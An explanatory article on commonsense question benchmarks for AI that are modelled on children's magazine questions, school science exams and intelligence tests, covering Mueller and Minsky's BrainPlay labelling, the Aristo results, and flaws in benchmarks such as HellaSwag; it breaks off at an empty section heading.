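# Commonsense question benchmarks for AI modelled on children's tests, and what they show about general intelligence

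## Why researchers ask machines questions written for children

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers compare AI systems using commonsense question benchmarks, whose items are short questions about everyday life. Since the 2010s they have taken items from children's magazines, intelligence tests and school exams, and have written similar ones themselves. They hope to measure common sense, which is everyday knowledge of things, people and events, and the ability to draw obvious conclusions from it. Five-year-olds have a good deal of common sense and almost no specialist learning, so questions written for them are a convenient way to test for common sense.

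The American children's magazine *Highlights* prints questions of this kind every month. Past examples include why every key doesn't open every lock, whether a tree is older than a leaf on it, and what might happen to someone who put a bee in a pocket. In *Using Thought-Provoking Children's Questions to Drive Artificial Intelligence Research*, Mueller and Minsky (2018) proposed that AI researchers adopt them. They called them thought-provoking children's questions (TPCQs), meaning questions that should make a child combine things he or she already knows. When they first circulated the paper in August 2015, they wrote that computers had mostly solved fact-based question answering, but that the children's questions were "wide open".

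That order of difficulty seems backwards to most people. For the solved side, Mueller and Minsky had in mind Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A quiz-show question is hard for a person because the fact is obscure, but somebody has written the fact down, so a computer can search a large library for candidate answers and rank them. Hardly anyone writes down why keys differ. To explain it, a child has to know that people lock doors to keep others out, imagine a world in which any key opens any lock, and notice that locks would then be pointless. Mueller and Minsky expected that most answers would likewise be missing from any collection of text, so a system would have to make the connection itself.

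They tested no system on the questions, so "wide open" was a judgement, but there was some evidence for it. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, made up three questions in the style of a children's intelligence test: why we wear sunscreen in summer, why it is bad to put a knife in your mouth, and what to do on seeing a strange grown-up lying in the street. They wrote that an average eight-year-old could answer all three, and that they knew of no AI system that reliably could. In December 2014 they typed the knife question into Bing, DuckDuckGo and Google and found nothing useful in the first five results from any of them. The trial was small, and a search engine is a poor stand-in for the best AI of the time, but the result fits the idea that people don't write down what is obvious. Davis and Marcus (2015) gave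 similar examples, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and called progress on common sense "extremely slow".

### What every schoolchild knows

Early in AI research, McCarthy (1959) observed in *Programs with Common Sense* that programmers were doing interesting work on problems that require high intelligence in humans. Programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted its play with experience. But McCarthy noted that no program could yet do certain elementary verbal reasoning that practically any human can do.

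As a remedy, McCarthy proposed a program, the advice taker, that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language. A person could improve its behaviour just by telling it things, much as one instructs another person, with little idea of how it worked inside. For this to work, the program would have to work out for itself what followed from each new statement. McCarthy therefore defined a program with common sense as one that works out, without prompting, "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from its existing knowledge and whatever people tell it. He did not say how wide the class had to be. A list of questions is one way to settle that, since whoever writes the list decides which consequences a program has to work out.

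In *Automating Common Sense*, the first chapter of a textbook on representing commonsense knowledge, Davis (1990) defined common sense as the knowledge of the world that every schoolchild has, plus the methods for making obvious inferences from it. He illustrated this with a passage from Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Benjamin Bunny* in which Peter eats nothing, says he would like to go home, and presently drops half the onions. Five-year-olds follow this easily, but they need ideas about quantity (half of the onions), physics (what happens to a thing one drops), goals (wanting to be at home) and communication, along with space, time, plans and needs. A program with a good theory of only one of these would not be able to follow the passage.

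McCarthy wrote of deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but Davis pointed out that much everyday reasoning lacks this guarantee. Someone who finds the mailbox empty may sensibly infer that their spouse has come home, and still be wrong. Many children's questions call for such inferences, so a good answer is often one of several plausible ones.

Davis concluded from the variety of knowledge involved that a complete theory of common sense would contain the kernel of a complete theory of human knowledge and intelligence. This is the main reason people think a child's question might bear on general intelligence. He also cautioned that the theories in his book came almost entirely from people born in the twentieth century and educated in Western culture, and he expected parts of them to look unnatural in other times and places. What "every schoolchild" knows may therefore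 be known by fewer children than the phrase suggests. Later benchmark builders have mostly said less about this limitation.

In *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by *IEEE Spectrum*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks listed four capabilities that any true artificial general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred.

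Ohlsson and colleagues cite Brooks's list in arguing for testing AI systems with a children's test, but Brooks himself did not want tests. A decade after making the list, he wrote in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* that he meant levels of competence, as judged by informed people with long experience of both the system and real children. He thought competitions lead people to put their effort into gaming the rules. His example was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Serious researchers largely ignored the tournaments built around it, and crude chatbots ended up winning them. He described a four-year-old as taking turns in a conversation among several people, carrying many minutes of context, talking in hypotheticals and working to conceal a lie. Separate written questions test only part of that, and they do not test the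 two-year-old's vision or the six-year-old's manual dexterity at all.

### Human mental tests as a target for AI

Other researchers thought the field needed tests and that psychologists had already made them. An early example is the program ANALOGY, described in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964). Evans took its task from college entrance tests because people widely treated such problems as a "touchstone of intelligence". Each problem is a set of line drawings, and the program has to pick which of five answer figures relates to figure C as figure B relates to figure A.

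In Evans's worked example, figure A is a dot above a triangle with a rectangle inside it. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C is a dot above a different shape, which has a Z inside it. The program first split each drawing into parts and computed relations among them, such as whether one part was inside or above another. It also found which parts of one drawing could be turned, resized or reflected to match parts of another. Then it generated rules that would change A into B, and loosened each rule just enough that it would also change C into exactly one of the answers. If several rules worked, it kept the one that had lost the least detail. Here the rule is to delete the dot and move the inner shape to the left of the outer one, which gives the answer with the Z on the left.

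Ohlsson and colleagues report that ANALOGY scored between slightly below the median for ninth-graders and slightly above the median for twelfth-graders, depending on the version. Unlike a teenager with that score, ANALOGY could not read the instructions, hold a conversation or find the way home. It worked from descriptions of the drawings, which Evans typed in by hand as coordinates of lines and arcs. So the program had skill at one task. Most people in this debate use "general intelligence" to mean ability that carries over to many different and unfamiliar tasks, although authors define it differently.

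In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a single program that would take a whole standard intelligence test, such as the Wechsler scale for adults, and would accept the instructions for each part as well as carry it out. Accepting the instructions is the more important condition, because if a programmer has to prepare the program separately for every kind of item, the generality comes from the programmer.

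Thirty years later Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, named this approach psychometric AI, after psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and traits. They argued that AI is, or at least in significant part ought to be, the building of systems that do well on human mental tests. Bringsjord (2011), in *Psychometric Artificial Intelligence*, described two versions of the position. In the simple version, doing very well on every established and validated intelligence test is both necessary and sufficient for being intelligent. The fuller version adds tests of other mental abilities, including mechanical skill and artistic and literary creativity, because many people find intelligence tests too narrow. The approach is attractive because tests give definite results, while people disagree about how to define intelligence. Some test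 questions also resemble ones a child might ask. One part of the adult Wechsler test, for example, might require the examinee to explain why car tyres are made of rubber and not, say, plastic.

Bringsjord connects the question of how broad a test must be to two old theories of human intelligence. Louis Thurstone thought intelligence was the capacity to solve many different kinds of problem, from verbal analogies to story understanding. Charles Spearman thought it was one underlying capacity, called *g*, which people draw on most heavily in abstract puzzles like those Evans used. On Spearman's view, a narrow test can be good evidence about a person, because people who do well on such puzzles tend to do well elsewhere. That link failed for ANALOGY, which could do nothing but solve such puzzles. The argument therefore favours testing AI systems on a wide range of problems, which a miscellany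 of children's questions can provide.

### Ranking children, and asking what nearly every child can answer

A children's intelligence test and a page of *Highlights* questions could both include "Why do people shake hands?" But the question would serve a different purpose in each, and a machine's score on the test would mean something different from its score on the *Highlights* page.

Ohlsson and colleagues describe an intelligence test as a fixed list of items and a set of norms. A norm is the distribution of scores in a sample of people of a given age, and a psychologist compares one person's score with it. The purpose is to show how a child performs relative to other children of the same age. An item that every child of that age gets right is useless for this, so test makers need items that some children fail.

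Other benchmark builders look for questions that almost anyone can answer, which a test maker would throw out. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which is not drawn from children's material, is one example. Each item is a sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small," "it" is the suitcase. Any normally competent speaker of English can tell which is meant, which is why Ohlsson and colleagues say the challenge is not a psychometric test. Mueller and Minsky put the *Highlights* questions in this category too, because they say most children can answer them within seconds, though they give no figures from children.

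A score of 90 means different things on an IQ test and on a benchmark of questions that nearly every child can answer. On the Wechsler scales, where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, an IQ of 90 is unremarkable, and about a quarter of children score lower. A machine that scores 90 per cent on the benchmark has missed one in ten of these easy questions, which would worry people if a child did it.

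Norms let a researcher say that a machine scored as well as an average child of four or seven, and track its equivalent age as it improves. Inferring ability from the score is harder and depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists establish construct validity with human samples, in which abilities tend to rise together as children grow. A machine's abilities may not rise together, so it can reach an average total by being very good at some things and very bad at others, as the knowledge base ConceptNet did when it earned the verbal IQ of an average four-year-old.

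A machine's failure on questions that everyone can answer is interesting without any such assumption. If practically every child can say what would happen to the bee, a machine that cannot say lacks something that practically every child has, though somebody has to check that the children really can. Researchers learn much less from success. A perfect score shows that the machine meets a low standard, but not how far it exceeds that standard or whether it reaches its answers the way a child does.

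In 2015, Mueller and Minsky asked how anyone could call AI systems intelligent if they could not answer questions that young children can. By late 2026, the leading language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, answer most such questions correctly when given them as text. They learned to do this from enormous amounts of writing, whereas McCarthy and Davis had expected researchers to write the knowledge down in logic. Even if failing these questions shows a lack of intelligence, it doesn't follow that answering them shows intelligence, and this matters more now that models usually succeed. A model that explains why every key doesn't open every lock may have combined what it knows about doors and strangers, as a child would, or it may have reproduced an explanation from its training text. One correct answer is not enough to tell which.

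## Where the questions come from

Who wrote a question, and why, partly determines whether a model could have found the answer in its training text. Magazine editors want questions that children will enjoy thinking about, examiners want questions that some pupils will get wrong, and AI researchers often want questions that machines will get wrong. Benchmark builders have used questions from all three groups, and have ended up with quite different ideas of what a child knows.

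### A magazine column

Mueller and Minsky took their questions from BrainPlay, a column in *Highlights* that was called Headwork until 2004. Each month it has about 20 questions for children aged five to twelve, in order of difficulty and without answers.

Mueller and Minsky turned the column into a task for machines. They added a requirement that the system, besides answering a question, produce any generalisations it has learned by answering. One of their examples concerns animals that hatch from eggs. The sample output lists animals and also states a rule, although the question requires only a list. The system has to notice by itself that there is something general to learn, much as a child who has named a hen, a duck and a robin might notice that they are all birds. McCarthy had wanted the same thing from his advice taker.

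Another BrainPlay question is why people usually make outdoor statues out of stone or metal and not wood or paper. The generalisation here is that anything you don't want damaged outdoors should be stone or metal. This is only a rule of thumb, since people also build fences and boats out of wood, but it applies to many things besides statues.

The 2015 version of the paper also described, but did not build, a machine that might learn such rules. It followed Minsky's idea of a "society of mind", in which intelligence comes from many different processes working together. Planners, physics simulators, language parsers and a memory for past episodes would run in parallel and draw on each other when needed. For the statue question, the system would already have learned from experiments in a simulated world that rain destroys paper and can rot wood. It would then simulate a statue in each material.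 A component called a critic would flag the damage to the wooden and paper statues as bad, and the system would form the rule from that. Mueller and Minsky expected no single mechanism for learning, whereas today's language models learned largely by one method, predicting text.

The column is useful as a source mainly because its questions are varied. Its editors don't have to cover a syllabus or rank their readers, so they can ask about subjects as different as statues and feelings. Mueller and Minsky sorted 244 of the questions by the knowledge and reasoning they require. The editors do have to keep children interested, though, so they have little reason to print questions whose answers are too obvious to be interesting. The magazine also prints no answers, so benchmark builders have no answer key for marking a machine's responses.

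### School science exams

School exams come with official answers. Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, argued that standardised school tests should be a key component of any measure of progress in AI. Both worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, where Etzioni was chief executive. They wanted programs to take the exams exactly as written, so that nobody could make them easier by rewording the questions. They also liked the range of difficulty, because a simple program could answer some questions while the hardest would still need a real advance.

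The main examples came from the New York Regents science exam for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old. The easiest questions ask for a definition, such as the word for the movement of soil by wind or water, and a search engine will find the answer, "erosion". Other questions describe a small experiment. In one, a student gives two identical plants the same soil and water but puts one near a sunny window and the other in a dark room, and the test-taker has to say what the experiment tests. A person gets to the answer, "light", by looking for the one condition that differs and knowing that a plant gets light near a sunny window but not in a dark room.

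The institute had started a project called Aristo in 2014 to build a program that could pass such exams. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Goes Up Against Fourth Graders on Science Tests* (2015), Aristo could work out in which season a rabbit's fur is thickest by combining a study guide's statement that bears grow thicker pelts in winter with the fact that rabbits are mammals too. But it was not close to passing. On fourth-grade multiple-choice questions, it scored about 75 per cent when there was no diagram and 45 per cent when there was. Multiple-choice questions made up only about two-thirds of the test, and Aristo could not attempt the rest. Even 75 per cent on all of them would have earned only about half the marks, below the pass mark of 65 per cent.

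Aristo did worse on older pupils' exams, scoring 63 per cent on eighth-grade questions and 41 per cent on twelfth-grade ones at about the same time, again leaving out diagrams and written answers. The institute then ran an open contest on eighth-grade science, which drew 780 teams (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016, *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*). The leading score rose from 32.5 per cent at the start to just over 59 per cent. Guessing gives about 25 per cent on questions with four options.

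Three years later Aristo scored 91.6 per cent on the eighth-grade questions and over 83 per cent on the twelfth-grade ones. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes the system as eight programs, or solvers, that each try to answer the question independently. One of the simplest solvers searches a large collection of text for a sentence that matches the question plus an answer option, and picks the option with the best match. The strongest solvers contributed most of Aristo's success. They use BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, which the team trained further on reading-comprehension tests and science questions. For each option, the solver retrieves some background sentences, joins them to the question and the option, and has the model score the combination.

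The team also tested Aristo on exams from 2017 to 2019, written after the project began, and it averaged 93.3 per cent on the eighth-grade papers, so it had not simply been tuned to one batch of questions. But that score covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade questions. Nearly half ask for a written answer about a diagram, and Aristo skipped those.

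Since then the exam questions have become routine for language models. The fourth- and eighth-grade Regents questions are now part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of 7,787 science questions for grades three to nine. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested ten general-purpose models on a sample of ARC. The models, some of them small and none built to pass science exams, scored about 88 per cent on average.

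### Questions written for machines

Ernest Davis, who had defined common sense as what every schoolchild knows, thought exams were the wrong place to look for it. In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, Davis (2015) proposed writing new multiple-choice tests instead, called SQUABU (Science QUestions Appraising Basic Understanding). The basic test would cover facts about the natural world that any ten-year-old in a developed country knows but that no school teaches, because they are too obvious.

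One of Davis's questions is when Sally's favourite cow, which died yesterday, will probably be alive again. The options range from tomorrow to a few years from now, plus never. Another is whether you can fold a watermelon. Davis expected these to be hard for programs because people rarely write down that dead cows stay dead or that watermelons don't fold. He also included questions about things that are possible but pointless, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon, because a program's designers would soon notice if the answer to every strange question was "impossible".

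He also wrote questions in pairs. In the first question of one pair, Joe picks up a jar with a tightly fastened lid and a few peanuts inside, shakes it and puts it back on the table. The reader has to say where the peanuts are now. The second question is the same except that the peanuts start out on the table. The wording is nearly identical but the answers differ, so a program that relies on the general gist of the text will probably get one of them wrong.

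A second test, for teenagers, would connect school science with ordinary experience. Davis describes a chemistry experiment in which oxygen bubbles up through water and collects in an upside-down beaker, and asks what would happen if the beaker had a hole in its base. The beaker starts full of water, so air would come in through the hole and the water would run out into the basin below. Even a student who knows the chemical equation has to picture the setup to work this out.

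SQUABU was a proposal, and Davis gave no results from either children or programs. He was confident that fourth-graders would do well on the basic questions, but less confident that high-school students would do well on theirs. He was also guessing which questions machines would find hard, and that changes over time. One question is whether any horses owned by a Virginia farmer who died more than 200 years ago are still alive. Davis wrote that he would not be very surprised if programs could handle this kind of problem in ten years, and they now can. If an author picks questions because machines fail them, the test may need replacing once machines improve, even if it was a fair test of common sense when it was written.

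### What an exam leaves out

In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Davis (2014) objects to exams because examiners, like the makers of intelligence tests, leave out anything that every pupil would get right. Davis calls the missing material science that "any fool knows". For example, a watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag, but a piece of it could. If your room is warm and it is cold outside, opening the window will make the room colder. An examiner can assume that a pupil who handles the hard questions knows these things, but can't assume the same of a machine. Davis could easily imagine a program that manipulates the equations of general relativity but has no understanding of how things work in the ordinary world.

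To see how large the gap was, Davis went through a practice paper for the SAT subject test in physics, an optional exam that some American university applicants took at the time. Only 8 of the 75 questions drew on knowledge of the everyday world, most of them in very minor ways. The one that drew on it most was about a ring hanging from a chain inside an aeroplane, where the student has to know, among other things, that the cabin floor is parallel to the wings. Practically all the questions on the fourth-grade Regents exam, by contrast, involved the real world. Davis thought the gap was less serious in biology, which supplied 23 of the 45 questions on the 2014 paper. He still thought the exam covered too little basic physics for testing a machine.

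Clark and Etzioni accepted that exams were unlikely to ask about folding a watermelon, but said that pupils need this sort of knowledge to answer the questions that exams do ask. In their best example, a student reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking and has to say which property she can most likely identify. To choose the right answer, shape, a pupil has to know that touch reveals shape and that you can't tell an object's colour without looking at it. These facts are very close to those on Davis's own list.

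They also argued that a researcher who makes up commonsense questions will tend to test his own idea of common sense and miss the rest, whereas exams have a natural diversity that no AI researcher chose. Etzioni told MIT Technology Review that using questions written for humans puts people and machines on an equal footing. Davis agreed that bias was a legitimate worry, and compared letting AI researchers write their own tests to putting foxes in charge of chicken coops. But he expected this bias to do much less damage than using a test meant for people.

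The disagreement about coverage is about whether a machine needs the same knowledge as a person to answer a question. If it does, the bag question tests common sense, even though it looks like a science question. But if the machine can choose "shape" because that word appears near "feel" more often than "color" does, the question tests very little. Davis thought a program could pass with hardly any of the basic knowledge, while Clark and Etzioni thought it would get stuck on the harder questions.

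After Aristo's exam result, Clark and colleagues tested it on several elementary skills without training it on them. In one test, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk, and the program has to work out how many objects he is holding. Aristo was right 6 per cent of the time, far below chance, because it often chose "three", which was rarely the answer. So a program could get over 90 per cent on the eighth-grade questions and still fail at simple counting, as Davis had warned. Clark and colleagues agreed that exams do not directly test simple counting, reasoning about time or obviously impossible situations.

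Other results were better for the exam's defenders. Aristo scored 94 per cent on questions that depended on the word "not", such as which of four people is not tall. It was also tested on pairs of questions in which changing one word, such as "negative" to "positive", reverses the answer. It got both questions right in 67 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Word association alone would not do that well, so the system had picked up some but not all of the skills that the exams seem to need.

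Neither side foresaw how a machine would pass. In 2014 Davis wrote that statistics over surface features could not solve the exam problems, and that solving them would almost certainly take major advances in knowledge representation and reasoning. Clark and Etzioni thought the harder questions required increasingly sophisticated models of the world, and said it would be startling if existing data-driven methods could answer them given more data and computing power. A new kind of language model, trained on far more text, eventually passed. Researchers still argue over how much of a model of the world such a system contains.

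Davis was right that a pass in 2019 was poor evidence of common sense. His objection matters less when choosing between today's leading models, because they can usually answer the watermelon and peanut questions too.

### Faulty questions

The official answers are sometimes wrong. One of Clark and Etzioni's showcase questions, from the 2011 Regents exam, is why a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The official answer is that the smooth road has less friction. Davis points out that this is bad physics. A rolling wheel does not slide along the road, so once there is enough friction to stop it slipping, more should hardly matter. With very little friction, you can hardly ride at all. A rough road is slow because the bicycle keeps going up and down. A pupil or program that knew this would do worse on the question.

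Davis found another mistake in the SAT practice paper. Two charged masses stay a fixed distance apart with nothing else acting on them, so their electrical repulsion must balance their gravitational attraction. The official answer is that both charges are positive, but they could also both be negative. A third question, about the best surface for a roller-skate race, has the answer "blacktop". Davis never heard that word as a child, because people where he grew up said "asphalt".

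Professional examiners wrote these questions. Many commonsense benchmarks instead rely on crowdworkers, who write questions for small payments, or on model-generated text. Davis surveyed more than a hundred commonsense benchmarks in 2023 and found widespread quality problems, as Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues note in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025). Balepur and colleagues later used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, most of them on science or common sense, against 19 rules that educators use for writing questions. Questions from student exams broke far fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or models. The exam questions were also more likely to appear word for word on flashcard and tutoring sites, where a model could have picked them up in training. On ARC, at least, this made little difference to scores. Ten models averaged 90 per cent on questions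 found online and 87 per cent on the rest.

Ambiguity is a particular problem for commonsense questions, because several answers are often reasonable. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 250 questions from two popular benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. They showed people one answer at a time and asked them to rate its plausibility from 1 to 5. In one question, Ash has retaken a test after failing it and feels redeemed, and the task is to choose how Ash will feel as a result. People rated "proud" 4.8 on average, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the official answer.

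The official answer differed from the most plausible one in 22.4 per cent of the questions. When people saw all the options together, the majority agreed with the official answer over 87 per cent of the time, so the mismatches don't mean that more than a fifth of the official answers are wrong. But the mismatched questions had more ambiguity and more answers that didn't fit the question. On the mismatched questions from Social IQa, the language models in the study agreed with the official answer 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 84 per cent on the others. Some of a model's apparent failures of common sense are therefore reasonable answers that the benchmark marks wrong. All the raters lived in the United States, so people elsewhere might find different questions ambiguous.

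Answer options can also reveal the right one. The best-known example is HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description of an everyday activity. The right endings came from existing text, and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. Chizhov and colleagues used a newer model to check all 10,042 questions in the public test. In 85 per cent of them, it found wrong endings that made no sense by themselves, such as one recommending car seats in "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

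The researchers then deleted the question from each HellaSwag item and left only the endings. On average, 68 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same, including some that were wrong both times. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 got about 92 per cent right with the question and 70 per cent without it, where guessing would give 25. A model can evidently do well on much of HellaSwag by avoiding badly written sentences. Winogrande, a large benchmark in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge, did not have this problem. Its options are single words, and a model that saw only the options did no better than a coin toss.

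A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have inferred what the question was, rather than exploited a flaw in the options. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the world. The researchers therefore asked models to guess the missing question as well, and counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guess was wrong. This cut the apparent rate of shortcuts on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, from 83 per cent to 6 per cent. On HellaSwag the rate was still 31 per cent. The exam questions that Aristo took seem to allow few shortcuts, since a version of the system trained on the options alone scored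 only 38 per cent.

Repairing a benchmark is harder than finding its faults. Chizhov's group released a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag called GoldenSwag. By Balepur and colleagues' count, the share of questions with more than one right answer fell from 18 to 4 per cent, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68 to 79 per cent. These counts are rough, since Chizhov's group had found more than one right answer in only 8 per cent of HellaSwag questions, and the model judges in Balepur's audit agreed only moderately with people about writing faults. Balepur's group also told GPT-5.2 which faults their checkers had found in TruthfulQA and asked it to rewrite the questions. The share with two or more faults fell from 97 to 64 per cent, but 56 per cent of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

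## Sorting questions by type, knowledge and reasoning

Even when the questions are well written, researchers can't tell from a total score what a system is bad at. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), the model Mistral-Large scored about 86 on a measure of common sense for statements about physical matters, but 79 for statements about social ones. To see differences like this, researchers have to sort the questions first, usually by what a person seems to need to answer them. Mueller and Minsky did this for a year of BrainPlay and concluded that its questions "span many aspects of intelligence".

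### A year of BrainPlay

They used the twelve issues of *Highlights* from 2000. Many entries in the column contain more than one question, as in "Would you rather wear a hood or a hat? Why?", so they split the entries into 375 subquestions. They then labelled only the first subquestion of each entry, which left 244. The rest are mostly short requests for an explanation or variations on the first question. Leaving them out made the job simpler, but the figures therefore don't show how often the column includes requests for an explanation.

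BrainPlay gives a machine less help than the exam questions Aristo answered. Mueller and Minsky classed 213 of the 244 questions (87 per cent) as open-ended, with no answer choices. Another 28 offer a choice, such as whether it is harder to ride a bike or to run fast, and three are yes-or-no questions. Almost half the questions also require more than one answer but don't specify how many. A separate label records whether anyone could list the correct answers in advance, which affects scoring.

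Each question also belongs to one of 19 classes, which describe its subject or its form. The largest class, facts, has only 14 per cent of the questions. Another 22 labels describe the knowledge a question needs, and nine describe the kinds of reasoning it seems to require. A question can have several of these labels, with an average of 1.6 for knowledge and 1.3 for reasoning. The table shows some of the labels from each group.

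| Group | Label | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Facts | 14% | How does a turtle protect itself? |
| Class | Caring | 11% | What could you do today to help someone else? |
| Class | What-if | 9% | If you could change your schedule at school, what would you change? |
| Class | Comparative | 8% | Is it easier to swallow a pill or a spoonful of medicine? |
| Class | Theory of mind | 6% | Otis quickly works out who the new swim coach is. How? (shortened) |
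| Knowledge | Scripts | 30% | Name a game you can play alone. |
| Knowledge | Plans and goals | 15% | Why do people make New Year's resolutions? |
| Knowledge | Physics | 12% | Is it easier to throw or to catch a ball? |
| Reasoning | Database retrieval | 38% | Who is the tallest person you know? |
| Reasoning | Simulation | 25% | Why might a bear with a cub be more dangerous than a lone bear? |
| Reasoning | Planning | 23% | What might happen if televisions everywhere stopped working? |
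| Reasoning | Comparison | 19% | What do elbows and knees have in common? |
| Reasoning | Arithmetic | 1% | In what year will you be able to register to vote? |

A script is a stored outline of a familiar situation, such as a birthday party or a visit to the dentist. Simulation means imagining how events would unfold. Database retrieval, the most common reasoning label, makes up more than a third of the column. It includes looking things up in one's own memory, so a search engine could not answer all of these questions. To name the tallest person they know, children have to think of people they have met and compare their heights, so Mueller and Minsky gave that question the comparison label too.

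About one question in six concerns the child's own experiences, preferences or circumstances, such as "Are you ticklish?" Mueller and Minsky kept these because they expected an autonomous AI system to have its own experiences and preferences. These questions suit today's language models poorly. A model asked how many inches it has grown in the past year can only decline to answer, explain that it has no body or make something up. Another ten questions require an action, such as drawing a heart in the air with a finger. Mueller and Minsky suggested that a system without a body could perform these in a three-dimensional simulator.

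### Labelling one question

Mueller and Minsky quote another *Highlights* question, "Why aren't pants pockets as big as backpacks?", but do not label it. It has no follow-up, so it doesn't need to be split. Its type is open-ended because it has no answer choices, and "reason" fits well as its class because it is a "why" question.

The next criterion is the number of answers, and this question has more than one. A child might say that a full pocket of that size would pull your pants down, that it would bang against your leg, or that you rarely need to carry so much. The knowledge needed includes physics, the human body and people's goals. To reach the first two answers, a child probably pictures someone trying to walk with an enormous pocket. Mueller and Minsky call this 3D simulation, a label they gave to the similar question of why we don't wear watches on our ankles.

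A second careful person could follow the same definitions and disagree at almost every step. They could class the question as comparative, because "as big as" makes a comparison, and set the number of answers at one, because one good reason would satisfy most parents. They could label the knowledge as properties of objects, since pockets and backpacks have typical sizes, and the reasoning as comparison. The two people would agree only that the question is open-ended.

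One problem is that the classes follow several principles at once. "Comparative" and "superlative" describe wording, "caring" describes a subject, and "theory of mind" describes a mental ability, working out what other people think and want. A question can easily fit two classes but gets only one. Mueller and Minsky put "What is the best smell in spring?" under superlative, although it also asks for a preference.

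Some of their other choices are surprising. They define planning as generating a sequence of actions to achieve a goal, but one of their examples is the question about televisions, where many people would think first of simulation. The yes-no label is also uncertain, because they count three such questions in the whole set, but four of the examples they print to illustrate their labels invite a yes or a no.

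They also revised the labels as they went, which is reasonable when exploring new material. But they don't report checking whether two annotators would choose the same labels, so it is unclear how much the percentages depend on who did the labelling.

### Which questions come last

The column runs from easy to hard, so a question's position roughly indicates its difficulty. Mueller and Minsky calculated the correlation between each label and a later position, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means the label tends to appear on later questions, a negative one means it tends to appear on earlier questions, and 0 means there is no connection. The highest correlations were 0.31 for caring and 0.26 for planning, and the lowest was −0.22 for questions that ask for an action. The correlation was slightly positive for simulation and slightly negative for retrieval.

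These relationships are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so whether a question is about caring accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in position. The figure is 7 per cent for planning and 5 per cent for action.

Chance probably explains some of the smaller correlations. With 244 questions, a label with no real connection to position would still show a correlation above 0.1 or below -0.1 about one time in eight. Mueller and Minsky used 65 labels and listed every correlation outside that range, so seven or eight of those listed could be flukes. The correlations for caring, planning and action are too large to dismiss as chance. The correlation for arithmetic is 0.13, but only three questions have that label.

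A question's position also reflects what the editors thought children would find hard, and Mueller and Minsky had no results from children to check that judgement against. Editors might prefer to end on a question about kindness. The order is a poor guide to what is hard for machines. A model that only produces text can't draw a heart in the air, as five-year-olds can, but it can easily list ways to help someone.

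### How much of intelligence the column covers

To support their claim about many aspects of intelligence, Mueller and Minsky compared their labels with the eleven parts of a handbook, *The Cognitive Neurosciences*. They found matches for six parts: learning; perception; movement; memory; language and abstract thought; and social neuroscience and emotion. The parts without a match cover development and evolution, visual attention, consciousness, research methods, and neuroscience and society. Research methods and the relation of neuroscience to society aren't aspects of intelligence, so six out of eleven slightly understates the coverage.

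But some of the matches are generous. The labels for shapes, sounds and smell count towards perception, yet a child names the best smell in spring from memory, without smelling anything. The match for learning comes from the added requirement that a system state its generalisations, not from a question label.

The theory-of-mind questions are doubtful too. Otis probably spotted the swim coach by a whistle or a clipboard, so a child who knows what coaches look like can answer without thinking much about Otis's mind. In another question, Ryan looks at a sliced apple and says someone must have sliced it a while ago. To answer, the child mainly needs to know that cut apples turn brown. Psychologists often test whether a child can keep track of a belief that differs from the child's own, and neither question requires this.

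A handbook's parts are topics that scientists study, so matching labels to them shows that BrainPlay's questions are varied, but not that they measure separate abilities. Showing that would require scores, for instance evidence that children who plan badly also do badly on the planning questions. The coverage is also uneven. A system that could do no arithmetic would lose about 1 per cent of the marks.

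One year of one American magazine is also a narrow sample of what children know. Scripts are the most common kind of knowledge in the set and the kind most likely to vary between places and decades. For example, New Year's resolutions are not universal, and a question about a family whose television suddenly loses reception might puzzle a child who has only watched videos on a tablet. Davis's warning about what "every schoolchild" knows applies here.

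### Questions generated to test one skill

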